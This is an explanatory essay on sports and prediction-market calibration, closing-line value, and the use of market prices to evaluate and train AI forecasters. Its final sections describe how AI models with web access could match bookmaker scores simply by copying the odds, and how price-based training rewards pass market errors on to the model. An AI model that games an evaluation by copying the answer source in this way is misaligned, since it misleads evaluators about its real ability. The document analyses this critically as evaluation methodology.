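Pitcan's main model estimates the strength of each club's attack and defense in Serie A, Italy's top soccer league, from past goals, counting recent matches more heavily. Pitcan blended the model's probabilities with the market's, which came from closing odds where available, with the bookmaker's margin removed by Shin's method. He chose the model's weight in the blend using six seasons and then tested the forecasts on the next seven (2,660 matches). The best weight was 0.000. It was also zero when chosen on the test matches themselves, which would have favored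 the model.

| Forecast for Serie A matches | Average log score (higher is better) | Most likely result was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | −0.962 | 54.8% |
| Model based on goals | −0.986 | 53.4% |
| Model based on shots on target | −0.996 | 52.9% |
| Past frequency of each result | −1.085 | 40.6% |

Goals may be too rare and random to measure how good a team is, so Pitcan built a second model from shots on target. A mixture of the two models gave the second a weight of 0.35, which shows that it contained information the first lacked. But in a mixture that included the market price, the second model got a weight of zero, as the first had. The price seems to have already included the useful information in both models.

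The market's advantage was in discrimination, but the goals model was slightly better calibrated for home wins. Its calibration slope was 0.995, compared with 1.103 for the market, and a slope above 1 means the probabilities are too cautious. On the market's fitted curve, home teams priced at 30% won about 26% of the time, and those priced at 80% won about 81%. Pitcan also tried giving the model a negative weight, which makes the market's probabilities more extreme, but the improvement on the test matches was so small that it could have been luck.

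These results don't rule out a better model. Neither of Pitcan's models included injuries or other team news, which the closing price can reflect, and a club's private data might also improve a forecast. Public AI systems have not clearly beaten the market either. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the best of seven language models had a Brier score of 0.497 on 104 World Cup matches, compared with 0.498 for closing odds.

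### Longshots

The best-known exception to good calibration is the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on favourites return more than bets on longshots. It is well established in pool betting, which is common at racetracks and pays winners from the losing stakes after the operator takes a cut. The difference in returns there is large, according to a 2010 paper by Snowberg and Wolfers cited by Vandenbruaene and colleagues. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Bettors may enjoy the risk or misjudge small chances, or bookmakers may be guarding against insiders, as in Shin's model.

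Even a small error in a longshot's probability is expensive for bettors. If its true chance is 1% and the odds imply 2%, people who back it lose half their money on average. If a team's true chance is 49% and the odds imply 50%, they lose only 2%. Both errors add the same 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, so a market can have an excellent Brier score and still overstate longshots' chances by a factor of two.

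NBA moneylines show little sign of this bias. Angelini and De Angelis measured a slope of 0.985, with a standard error of 0.044. The slope would be above 1 if longshots were overpriced and favourites underpriced. But few NBA teams have extreme prices, and the results for those teams were erratic, so we can't tell from this study whether teams given a 2% chance win 2% of the time.

Findings in other American sports conflict. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, cites studies that found the opposite bias, with favourites overpriced, in baseball and hockey moneylines. *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?* cites a 2023 study by T. R. Robbins that found longshot biases in several North American sports, though none was large enough for bettors to profit consistently.

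### Calibration changes during a game

A July 2026 study by Moshrefi shows that a market can be well calibrated at one time and badly calibrated at another. It covers 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games between March and May 2026. Moshrefi grouped the trades by how long they were made before the market closed. Each market closes when the game ends, so many of these trades were made during play.

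Between four hours and 30 minutes before the end of a game, teams won about as often as their prices implied. A typical NBA game lasts two hours and 20 minutes, so this period includes the last prices before the game starts. In the final ten minutes, prices were no longer well calibrated in any of the three sports. They were least accurate in hockey, where teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

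Moshrefi suggests that traders who are about to lose money pay extra for contracts on the leading team, as a kind of insurance. That explanation seems wrong, because the extra demand would make those contracts too expensive, and in these data they were too cheap.

Slow price adjustment is a better explanation. Angelini and De Angelis found that when events in a game changed a team's estimated chance by 10 percentage points, the price moved by only 6.4 points within the same minute, then kept moving in the same direction for several minutes. A bet on a team that had just pulled ahead would be too cheap during those minutes, but trading costs were high enough to wipe out the profit.

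Part of the effect may also come from sorting trades by how long before the end of the game they were made, since nobody knows in advance when a game will end. If a losing hockey team ties the score in the last minute, the game goes to overtime, and trades at that team's low price then fall more than ten minutes before the end. Moshrefi's final group therefore leaves out some comebacks, which would make its low prices look worse than they were when people traded.

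Prices can also be accurate for single games but inaccurate for combinations of games. A parlay is a bet that pays only if several results all happen. If the games are independent, its fair price is the product of the individual prices. On Kalshi, parlays on two to four games cost about as much as that product, but the median parlay on ten games cost 22% more than it. Overall, parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time.

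### Why profitable rules keep appearing in print

Researchers who try enough betting rules will find some that seem to make money. If someone tests 20 unrelated rules that all just break even, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With only 20 tests, this raises the required *z* to about 3.

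Vandenbruaene and colleagues recommend that threshold for all research on betting rules. Of the 628 tests they reviewed, 7% showed a significant profit by the usual standard and none did with *z* above 3. The 7% is more than luck alone would produce in a random set of worthless rules, but this set was far from random. Journals prefer to publish profitable rules, and researchers often test near-copies of a promising one, such as betting on home underdogs of 8.5 points and then of 9 points in the same seasons. Three papers supplied 40% of the significant profits. Rules tested on more games also tended to have win rates closer to 50%.

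The hurdle is so strict that a rule with a real advantage can fail it. A rule that wins 55% of its bets would need about 3,300 bets to pass, or nearly 13 NFL seasons of betting on every game. The review also covers only simple published rules, so it can't show whether skilled bettors have better methods that they keep to themselves.

A betting rule for NFL playoff games failed when other researchers checked it. In 1999, Vergin and Sosik reported that home underdogs in the playoffs covered the spread more than 70% of the time. They also tested home teams in Monday night games and in playoff games generally. In 2001, Gandar, Zuber and Lamb found that home teams did no better than chance against the spread in later NFL playoffs and a large sample of NBA games.

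Testing a single rule can also amount to testing many if its settings are adjustable. Ramesh, Mostofa and colleagues (2019), in *Beating the House*, reported profits in five American leagues from a rule with two adjustable cutoffs for deciding when to bet. They chose the cutoffs that gave the highest total return on their sample. They checked for overfitting by resampling the same games, which is no substitute for testing the rule on new ones. The rule also took the best odds from as many as 16 casinos, so any real profit might come from finding a casino with unusual odds, even if the market as a whole was accurate.

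Sometimes the problem is bad data. In 2023, Ramirez, Reade and Singleton reported returns of up to 29% from betting on women's tennis players whose Wikipedia pages had received unusually many views before a match. Clegg and Cartlidge (*Not feeling the buzz*, 2023) reproduced the results and found that much of the profit came from one bet on Polona Hercog. The dataset listed odds that would return 5.50 times the stake, but the best price recorded anywhere in the market was 2.10. Because the inflated odds looked like a bargain, the strategy staked 39% of its betting money on Hercog, who won. Without that bet, the two main versions of the strategy went from gains of 17% and 29% to losses of 7% and 6%.

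One version still made 12%, by betting only on closely matched players. Clegg and Cartlidge calculated that random betting would do as well only 0.2% of the time. This was the best of at least seven versions, but seven independent tries would raise that chance to only about 1.4%, so choosing the best version does not convincingly explain the profit by itself. The strategy may have worked for a while, but when they continued the test from 2020 to August 2023, it made no further money, and page views no longer predicted errors in the odds.

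### Accurate lines still miss by a lot

Even an accurate line is a poor guide to the final margin of a single game. Under Stern's model, the spread misses the margin by more than nine points in half of all NFL games and comes within three points in only about one in six. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* concludes that the line is not a good indicator of the actual margin in individual games, even though the average error is close to zero.

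Picking the winner is also difficult. The market's favourite lost about a third of the NFL games in Boulier and Stekler's sample. In Serie A, using the league's past frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins as the forecast for every match would have given a Brier score of 0.657, summed over the three results. The market scored 0.572, only 13% better.

Some of the remaining error must be unpredictable luck, and some may come from information that nobody has used yet. The Brier score alone can't show how much comes from each. The evidence that the market is hard to improve on is that newspaper rankings, public team ratings and models built from goals or shots have all failed to do better. A forecaster who could add something to the market's forecast would get a weight above zero in Pitcan's test.

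## Closing-line value: what it measures and when it misleads

Pitcan needed thousands of matches to test whether a model adds anything to the market price. Bettors want an answer sooner, and many get one by comparing the odds they took with the closing odds. A bet's closing-line value, or CLV, is the percentage by which the bettor's odds were better than the closing odds. A bettor can calculate it as soon as the game starts.

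### Two versions of the number

CLV is easiest to calculate with decimal odds, which give the total payout per dollar staked. A $1 bet at 2.10 pays $2.10 if it wins, including the original dollar. The implied probability is one divided by the odds.

Suppose both sides of a game close at 1.95. Each side has an implied probability of 51.3%, and the two add up to 102.6%. Removing the bookmaker's margin leaves a fair probability of 50% for each side. A bettor who took 2.10 earlier in the week can measure CLV in two ways:

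- **Against the quoted close:** odds taken / closing odds − 1 = 2.10/1.95 − 1 = 7.7%
- **Against the fair close:** odds taken × fair closing probability − 1 = 2.10 × 0.50 − 1 = 5.0%

If the fair closing probability is the true chance, CLV against the fair close is the bettor's expected profit per dollar staked. CLV against the quoted close is always higher, and it can be positive for a bet that loses money on average. Odds of 1.98 beat the quoted close by 1.5%, but someone who wins half of such bets loses 1% of the money staked. To break even in this market, a bettor needs a CLV of 2.6% against the quoted close. On a point spread with both sides at −110, the bettor needs 4.8%.

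Matter of Stats' *Do You Have Closing Line Value?* includes the bookmaker's margin in its definition of closing-line value (CLV). Under this definition, a bet has positive CLV only if it would have a positive expected return at the close, assuming the bookmaker's final price accurately estimates the true chances.

With point spreads, a bettor who beats the closing line gains points instead of a higher payout. If Seattle's closing Super Bowl spread of −4.5 was fair, an early bet on Seattle at −3.5 had a 52.9% chance of winning under Stern's model. At odds of −110, the expected profit is 0.9% of the stake, so a full point of movement only just covers the bookmaker's margin.

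### Why bettors trust it more than their results

Luck has a much larger effect on profits than on CLV. A bet at −110 either loses the whole stake or wins 91% of it. For a bettor with a true edge of 2%, meaning an expected profit of 2% of the money staked, the standard deviation of the profit on one bet is 95.2% of the stake. The average profit is two standard errors above zero when the number of bets reaches

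*n* = (2 × 0.952/0.02)² ≈ 9,100.

That is about 35 seasons of betting on every NFL game. CLV varies far less from one bet to the next. If its standard deviation is 5%, the same calculation gives

*n* = (2 × 0.05/0.02)² = 25.

The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the sport and on how early the bettor bets. The betting analyst Joseph Buchdahl puts it at about 10% for even-money bets, which would raise the 25 bets to 100. Buchdahl, in *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, argues that as few as 50 bets may be enough to show that a bettor who consistently beats the close isn't just lucky. (The article appears on the website of a service that sells alerts about changes in odds, so its publisher has an interest in the answer.)

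Both calculations assume that the bets are independent, but bets made for the same reason are often correlated. If someone backs 25 underdogs in a week when the public turns against favourites, the odds on most of them will shorten together. With an average correlation of 0.1 between bets, the standard error of the mean CLV never falls below 1.6%, however many bets there are, so an edge of 2% would never be two standard errors from zero.

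The CLV calculation also assumes that the fair close is unbiased. Without that assumption, 25 bets can show that a bettor beats the closing price, but not that doing so is profitable.

### When a price can stand in for the outcome

CLV applies to bets, but the same idea works for any probability forecast, and a little algebra shows exactly what it requires. Let *f* and *p* be two forecasts of the same event, both made before the close. Let *X* be the outcome (1 or 0), and let *C* be the fair closing probability. The difference between the forecasts' squared errors is

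(*f* − *X*)² − (*p* − *X*)² = (*f* − *p*)(*f* + *p* − 2*X*).

A negative difference means that *f* did better. Scoring the forecasts against the close instead replaces *X* with *C* and gives (*f* − *p*)(*f* + *p* − 2*C*). Subtracting this from the first expression leaves

−2(*f* − *p*)(*X* − *C*).

Now suppose that *C* equals the expected outcome given all information at the close, including the two forecasts. The remaining surprise *X* − *C* then averages zero whatever the gap between *f* and *p*, so the leftover term also averages zero. The expected difference between the two forecasts' squared errors is therefore the same whether they are scored against the close or the outcome.

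If the close is wrong, let *b* be the true probability minus *C*. Then

outcome-based difference − price-based difference = −2E[(*f* − *p*)*b*],

where E means the average over many games. The price-based score is therefore off only to the extent that the forecasters' disagreements line up with the market's mistakes.

In the earlier Super Bowl example, the forecasts were 60% and 72%, the close was 67% and the true chance was 60%. The first forecaster should do better by 0.0144 when scored against outcomes, which is the square of the other's 12-point error, but does worse by 0.0024 when scored against the close. The formula accounts for the full difference between these two results: −2 × (−0.12) × (−0.07) = −0.0168.

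Errors like this cancel out over many games if they are unrelated to which forecaster gives the higher probability. A market could be seven points off in every game and still rank forecasters correctly. But a small error that always goes in the same direction can distort the ranking more. *Profiting from overreaction in soccer betting odds* found that odds react too strongly to runs of good and bad results. Suppose the market overrates teams on winning streaks by two percentage points, and a forecaster who discounts streaks gives those teams five points less than a rival does. The price-based score then understates the first forecaster's advantage by 0.002 in those games. For comparison, the Brier score of NBA prices improves by only 0.005 over the last 24 hours before a game.

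Statisticians have proved more general versions of this result. Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, build on a 2011 paper by Andrew Patton about forecasts of volatility, which is how much a financial price moves. Nobody can observe volatility directly, so evaluators use substitutes. Holzmann and Klar show that a substitute with the right mean preserves the expected difference between two forecasts' scores. If it is also less noisy than the original target, the comparison becomes more precise. Their proof covers a family of scores, including squared error.

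A less noisy target can make a better forecast much easier to identify. In one simulation, Holzmann and Klar compared a correct volatility model with three simpler ones over 1,000 daily forecasts. The correct model's advantage was at most about one standard error when they scored the forecasts against each day's squared return, but between 3.5 and 4 standard errors when they used returns measured every five minutes.

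For squared error, the variance of the score difference is 4(*f* − *p*)² times the variance of the target. The outcome of an even game has a variance of 0.25. If the fair probability typically moves by 2.5 percentage points between the forecast and the close, the variance of the closing price is 0.000625, or 1/400 of that.

A biased closing price also gives forecasters a reason to misreport. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove that scoring forecasts by their squared distance from a substitute for the outcome, such as the closing price, rewards honesty if and only if the substitute is unbiased. Individual prices can be wrong as long as they average out to the true probability. But a forecaster who believes that Seattle has a 60% chance, and expects the market to close at 67%, gets the best expected score by announcing 67%.

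### Do lines move toward the truth?

A single game can't show whether the closing line is biased, because nobody observes the true probability. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) makes this point about any comparison between a forecaster and a market. Researchers have to look for patterns over many games, and they have mostly asked whether closing lines are better than earlier lines.

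Alpha Architect's *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* summarizes a paper by Miller and Rapach on three successive lines for games in the 1972 NFL season. A single oddsmaker set the first line at the start of the week. Bets from a group of eight to ten people shaped Tuesday's opening line, and bets from the wider public shaped the closing line. Miller and Rapach found that the lines became more informative as the week went on. They used encompassing tests, which, much like Pitcan's mixture, check whether one forecast contains useful information that another lacks.

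The lines also had predictable errors. Bettors paid too much attention to whether a team had covered the spread the week before, and the lines underrated four prestigious teams. Someone who rated those teams higher would have been right but looked worse when scored against the line. Four expert gamblers in the data made significant profits. These findings come from one season, though, and one of the four prestigious teams was the Miami Dolphins, who won every game that year.

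*The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* found no significant difference between opening and closing lines as predictors. This is weak evidence against the closing line, because scores vary so much that a better line would have only slightly smaller errors. Correcting a one-point error in every game would lower the mean squared error only from about 193 to 192.

The most direct challenge to CLV comes from Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, which finds that prices tend to move too far before the game. The data cover 59,592 games in four American leagues between 1985 and 2013, with 117,442 contracts on spreads, moneylines and total points. Moskowitz converted each line into a price and regressed the return from the close to the final result on the return from the open to the close. The slope shows what the moves were worth:

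- If closing prices are right, the earlier move predicts nothing about the later one, and the slope is 0.
- If the moves are pure noise, the results reverse them completely, and the slope is −1.

The slope was −0.46 for spreads and −0.44 for total points, so results reversed nearly half of the average move. On these figures, a spread bet that gained 5% in value by the close would keep a gain of only about 2.7%. This happened partly because bettors bet on teams with good recent records, which pushed prices up before the game. Results reversed those moves completely, but betting against them would not have been profitable because the gains were smaller than the bookmaker's margin.

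For moneylines the slope was −1.04, which would make CLV worthless there. That figure is doubtful because in basketball and football alone the moneyline slope was −1.15 and the spread slope was −0.46, although both bets depend on the same teams and news. Recording errors may explain part of the reversal. If a dataset lists a closing price that is too high, the move before it looks too large and the move after it looks too small, which produces a negative slope even in an accurate market.

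Moskowitz also considered whether the reversals happen because bookmakers exaggerate price changes to protect themselves from well-informed bettors. If so, reversals should be larger in heavily bet games, where bookmakers have more to lose, but they were about the same size in lightly bet games.

Studies with other data also find overreaction. Simon (2025), in *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, followed the odds at four bookmakers for 3,681 Major League Baseball games. After moving in one direction, the odds tended to move back, and for day games on weekends, the odds at the start of the game were significantly worse forecasts than the odds 90 minutes earlier. Bouchard (2019) compared baseball's opening and closing lines and found that larger moves were less accurate on average. Sung, McDonald and colleagues found signs of overreaction in 6,058 markets on a betting exchange, where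 customers bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker.

Another test is to treat the fair close as the truth and see whether bettors earn the profit it implies. The bookmaker Pinnacle is the usual choice because it accepts bets from winners. *A view from the Pinnacle* ran this test on 22 European soccer leagues from the 2019–20 season onward, simulating a bet whenever another bookmaker offered better odds than Pinnacle's fair close. The fair close implied a 4.3% profit on the 23,418 bets, and they made 3.5%. From 2023–24 onward, the implied profit on 6,806 bets was 4.2%, but they made only 1.9%.

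The recent drop could be luck. The standard error for 6,806 even-money bets is 1.2 percentage points, and it is higher for bets at longer odds. Some shortfall would occur even if Pinnacle's odds were right on average, because a bet qualifies only if another bookmaker gives the result a lower chance than Pinnacle does, and Pinnacle's estimate is most likely to be too high in those cases. The term (*f* − *p*)*b* accounts for this selection effect.

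Closing lines are informative, but treating 5% closing-line value (CLV) as 5% profit may overstate the bettor's profit. Telling a true profit of 5% from one of 2.7% takes roughly 7,000 results. One bettor rarely has that many, but researchers can pool games across bettors and seasons. CLV saves an individual bettor time only because other people have already checked closing lines against results.

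### The argument over whether CLV means profit

Many American bettors treat CLV as the best measure of skill. The best-known advocate, a professional bettor called Spanky, has said that bets that beat the closing line guarantee long-term success. Advocates reason that odds adjust to new information until the game starts. If the odds repeatedly move in favour of a bettor's picks after the bets are placed, the bettor probably had information, or a better way of using it, before the market did.

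In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, Whelan tested the popular version of this claim on NBA moneylines. The data cover 3,670 games over three seasons, with quotes from about ten American bookmakers at six times, from a day before each game to ten minutes before. Whelan used the median of the bookmakers' final quotes as the closing line and did not remove the margin. He then sorted all the quotes into ten equal groups by CLV and calculated the return from betting at the quotes in each group.

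About half of the quotes had positive CLV. Bets with positive CLV did better than bets with negative CLV, but three of the five positive groups lost money. The top group made 11.4%, while the second-best group, with an average CLV of 5%, made only 0.2%. When Whelan used only the quotes from a day before the game, the top group made 16% and the bottom group lost 25%.

Whelan concludes that positive CLV doesn't guarantee a profit, because a bettor also has to overcome the bookmaker's margin. In the NBA, the margin costs an average bettor 4.5% of the money staked. Spanky accepts this, and said on a podcast in 2021, "You gotta beat it enough to overcome the bookmaker's vig," meaning the margin. Whelan argues that most bets with positive CLV don't meet this condition, and complains that popular advice leaves it out. Some of that advice comes from websites that refer customers to bookmakers and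 earn more when those customers lose more.

The same numbers support measuring CLV against the fair close. A bettor who loses 4.5% at closing odds should make 0.3% at odds 5% better, since 1.05 × 0.955 = 1.003. The group with 5% CLV made 0.2%. If results had completely reversed these moves, as the moneyline slope in Moskowitz suggests, the group would have lost about 4.5%. Whelan's data therefore undermine the popular slogan but give no sign that the NBA close is biased.

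They don't provide a way to make money either. Whelan sorted the quotes by closing odds, which no bettor could have known in advance, so nobody could have chosen to bet only on the top group. The many quotes for each game also share one result, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of quotes.

CLV is less reliable in college basketball. Whelan found that the easiest way to get CLV there is to bet early on big underdogs, but the closing odds on those teams are so poor that even a lot of CLV doesn't make the bets profitable. Removing the margin from the closing odds may not fix this, because a longshot bettor's measured skill can then depend mostly on the formula used to remove it. If a bettor got decimal odds of 15 on the +1100 underdog from the earlier table, which closed at 12, the bet beat the quoted close by 25%. With the margin removed, its CLV is +21% under proportional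 scaling, −2% under Shin's method and −17% under the power method.

### Does CLV show that probabilities are calibrated?

A bettor can have excellent CLV even if their probability estimates are terrible. Suppose a team's fair price implies a 50% chance of winning, and two bettors back it at decimal odds of 2.00. One thinks its true chance is 56%, and the other thinks it is 90%. If the fair closing price implies 55%, both have a CLV of 10%, because CLV depends only on which side they backed and when.

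The squared distance between each forecast and the fair close distinguishes the two bettors. It is 0.0001 for the first and 0.1225 for the second. Repeating the market's 50% would have scored 0.0025, so the second bettor's forecast was much worse than the market's, even though it was right about the direction of the move.

An evaluator can also use closing prices to check calibration. If a forecaster gave each of 100 teams a 70% chance of winning, the evaluator can average the fair closing probabilities for those teams. An average of 62% suggests the forecaster is overconfident. This check needs far fewer games than counting wins, because closing prices are less noisy than results.

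Scoring forecasts against closing prices is only as reliable as the prices. If teams that close at 2% win only 1% of the time, a forecaster who says 2% gets a perfect score, and one who correctly says 1% gets a worse one. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found this favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi, even though prices there became more accurate as markets approached their close.

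The evaluator may also have more than one closing price to choose from. Hegarty and Whelan compared two kinds of odds on the same European soccer matches. Ordinary odds on a home win, draw or away win had a strong favourite-longshot bias, while the Asian handicap market, which gives one team a head start in goals, produced efficient forecasts. A forecaster with the same bias as the ordinary odds would look better when judged against them than against the handicap odds.

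### Scoring well without insight

The easiest way to get positive CLV is to find a bookmaker that is slow to update its odds. Suppose news breaks, most bookmakers cut their odds on a team to a fair price of 2.00, and one still offers 2.10. Anyone who bets at 2.10 gets a fair CLV of 5% without forecasting anything, as long as the fair price is still 2.00 at the close.

Splitting CLV into two factors shows how much of it came from shopping around. If *o* is the odds taken, *m* is the market's fair probability at the time of the bet and *C* is the fair closing probability, then

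1 + CLV = (*o* × *m*) × (*C*/*m*).

The first factor is how good the odds were compared with the rest of the market, and the second is how far the market then moved in the bettor's favour. In the example, the factors are 1.05 and 1.00, so all of the CLV came from the stale quote. If a bettor takes 1.95 when the market is at 50% and the market closes at 55%, the factors are 0.975 and 1.10. That bettor's CLV is 7.3%, and all of it comes from anticipating the move.

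Buchdahl's main example is of the first kind. It consists of 952 soccer bets at other bookmakers whose odds looked too generous compared with Pinnacle's. In 756 of them the other bookmaker's odds shortened or stayed the same, and the average shortening was nearly 4%. Buchdahl presents this as evidence that the method works, and it may be good evidence that the method makes money. A separate set of nearly 20,000 bets made a profit of 3.4%, close to the 4.0% that the odds implied. But the method relies on Pinnacle's knowledge of soccer, since the bettor only has to compare prices.

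*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) tested a similar rule on the closing odds of 479,440 soccer games. The rule was to bet when one bookmaker's odds were far enough above the average across bookmakers. It needed no model of the sport because the average odds accurately predicted how often the bets would win. These bets would have zero CLV against the closing odds of the bookmaker that took them, but positive CLV against the market average. Anyone reporting CLV should therefore say which closing odds they used.

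A bettor can also earn CLV from other bettors' mistakes. If the public chases recent winners, as Moskowitz found, then backing those teams when the line opens will tend to produce CLV, but the game results later cancel the gain. Predicting how other bettors will behave is a real skill, but a different one from predicting games.

Bettors can also move the line themselves, because bookmakers react to bets from customers they respect. Moskowitz notes that when any of three leading bookmakers moves a line, others follow even if they have taken no significant bets on the game. A large bet with one of the three may therefore shorten the odds everywhere. Unless other bettors push the line back before the game starts, the bet has positive CLV whether or not it was a good one. This is most likely in minor leagues, where few people bet.

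The line can also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the game. *A view from the Pinnacle* mentions arbitrage bettors as a possible cause of Pinnacle's recent decline. These bettors back opposite sides at different bookmakers to guarantee a profit, and their bets may push Pinnacle's closing odds in the wrong direction.

Someone forecasting probabilities can also take a shortcut by copying the current price, which is usually close to the final price. Pitcan criticizes a common version of this in soccer research, where a model takes bookmakers' odds as an input and then gets credit for being almost as accurate as the bookmakers. Setting *p* in the earlier formula to the market price at the time of the forecast fixes this. A forecaster who copies that price then has a score difference of exactly zero, and only forecasts that anticipate later price moves do better.

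### Skill that CLV misses

CLV can also understate a bettor's edge. Buchdahl points out that bettors with original models may show no CLV at first, because bookmakers don't yet know to adjust their odds after those bets. In that case, the bettors' forecasts contain information that is missing from the closing odds.

*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) goes further and covers ways to profit from models that are less accurate than the market but make different mistakes. Suppose a team's true chance is 60%, the fair market price is 67% and a model's estimate is 50%. The model is off by ten points and the market by seven, but the model is right that the team is overpriced, and a bet on its opponent at the fair market price of 33% has an expected profit of 21%. The model's forecast would still score badly on squared distance from either the closing price or the true chance.

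Someone who always bets just before the game starts has a CLV of zero against the quoted close, however good the bets are. If they bet at odds of 1.95 on teams that the market prices at 50% but that really win 55% of the time, their CLV against the fair close is −2.5%, while their expected profit is 7.3%. Only the results of the bets can show that they are profitable, and it would take about 700 bets for the expected profit to be two standard errors above zero.

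## Market prices as the yardstick for AI forecasts

Researchers who evaluate AI forecasters often wait even longer for results than sports bettors do, and they too have turned to market prices because of the wait. They use a price as a stand-in for an outcome that nobody knows yet, as a forecast for the AI to beat, or as information that the AI sees before it answers. When one evaluation combines these uses, an AI can score well just by copying the price.

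### Prices in place of outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark for AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as stock prices and conflict records.

Market questions can take years to settle. ForecastBench's original rule scored each forecast on an unsettled question by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast on the question's platform. As with closing lines, this ranks forecasters correctly only if the crowd's errors are unrelated to the forecasters' disagreements.

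The rule no longer seems to apply. Dominus (2026) analyzed the benchmark's code and data in *The Copier Line* and describes scoring that uses only settled market questions. For example, the human forecasters' score shifted slightly in July 2026 when one more of their questions settled.

Other researchers still use prices this way. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents search the news independently and a supervising agent checks the points on which they disagree. A last step moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. In August 2025, the researchers hid market prices from the system and had it forecast 1,750 questions from markets that were still open. The mean squared difference between its forecasts and the market prices was 0.052 with news search and 0.091 without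 it.

They took the smaller distance as a sign that search improves forecasts, and the few available outcomes were consistent with this. On 64 markets that closed within days, search improved the Brier score from 0.361 to 0.100.

Distance from the price is much less useful for comparing the AI with the market. A mean squared distance of 0.052 corresponds to a typical gap of 23 percentage points, so the AI or the market was often badly wrong. If the prices were the true chances, the AI's Brier score should be 0.052 worse than the market's. On the 64 closed markets it was 0.011 better, but that sample is too small to show which forecasts better, and markets about to close may differ from those with months to run.

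### Training on prices

A price can also serve as the answer key when a model is trained. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models on the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. The model saw each question with a short AI-written news summary and produced 16 answers. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. If *p* is the market price and *q* is the model's forecast, the score was

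*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is the log score the model should expect if the price is the true chance.

Levy uses prices because single outcomes are noisy. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but in five rolls out of six, training on the outcome gives the highest reward to a forecast of zero. To measure the effect of this noise, Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. Some models trained on the true answers, while others trained on random outcomes that were 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise. The first group got about 75% of the problems right. The second got about 65%, slightly worse than models rewarded only for formatting their answers correctly. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that a flaw in the training method probably weakened the results for outcome-based training, so the advantage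 of prices may be smaller than these results suggest.

On the Polymarket questions, training raised the smallest model's average score from −1.66 to −0.42. Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 without this training. But the score measures agreement with the market, so the small model's higher score doesn't show that it was better at predicting events. Claude also gained more from longer news summaries than the small models did.

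Models of three sizes all stopped improving at about the same level. Levy blames the thin summaries. In one example that supports this, a summary wrongly indicated that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in a way that would settle the question as "yes". The model answered 100%, while the market price was close to zero.

Pricing errors can also carry over to the model, because its reward is highest when its forecast equals the price. Random errors should largely average out in training, since the model can't predict them from a news summary, and its forecasts could even end up more accurate than the individual prices. But if longshots are always overpriced, the model will learn to overprice them too.

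### Drawing level with the closing odds

*LLM-SoccerArena* compared seven AI models' forecasts for the 2026 soccer World Cup with bookmakers' odds. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.497, against 0.498 for the closing odds. It made those forecasts two hours before kickoff with access to web search.

A gap of 0.001 is far too small to show a real difference over 104 matches. Gemini's forecasts from a day before kickoff scored 0.506, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.433 to 0.587. Gemini also had the best score of the seven models, and the best of any group has usually had some luck. None of the 21 pairwise comparisons between the models showed a significant difference.

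The more serious problem is that the models could look up the odds. With web access, they mentioned markets or odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than without it. A model that found the closing odds, removed the bookmaker's margin and repeated the resulting probabilities would score 0.498 without any knowledge of soccer. We'd therefore expect a forecaster that relies on the odds to match the market's score.

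The models may have used other information as well. Web access improved their average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512 a day before kickoff, and their explanations also mentioned recent form, injuries and lineups far more often. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the odds.

The seven models' forecasts were also too similar to count as seven independent successes. The average correlation between any two models' probabilities was 0.943, and averaging the forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.005 over a typical model. The forecasts may have been similar because the models read the same odds or learned much the same things in training.

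Models can come close to the market without seeing any odds. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models forecast 44 World Cup events: the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches. The models had no web search, and their training data ended between May 2024 and July 2025. They discussed each event in short messages until they agreed on a forecast. The average forecast of several such groups of models was statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket prices (*p* = 0.26). When the models forecast separately and the researchers averaged the answers, the market was more accurate in 30 of the 44 events.

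These models can't have copied the odds, so the result is better evidence of independent skill than a draw by a model with web access. But it also shows that a draw proves little, because 44 events were too few to show a clear advantage for the market even though it had a year of news that the models lacked.

### Trading against the price

An AI that has to trade gains nothing by copying the market price, since a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to buy or sell. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat profit as a harder test than ordinary forecasting. They gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%.

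The same models also traded on Polymarket from 9 February and lost an average of 1.1%, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same period. Their forecasting ability can't have differed that much between the two exchanges. On Kalshi they could trade only a fixed list of 29 series of markets, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or found better prices.

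The individual Polymarket results show how loosely profit and accuracy are connected:

| Model | Settled positions that won | Return | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none settled | 0.00% | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 10.5% | −0.09% | 95 |
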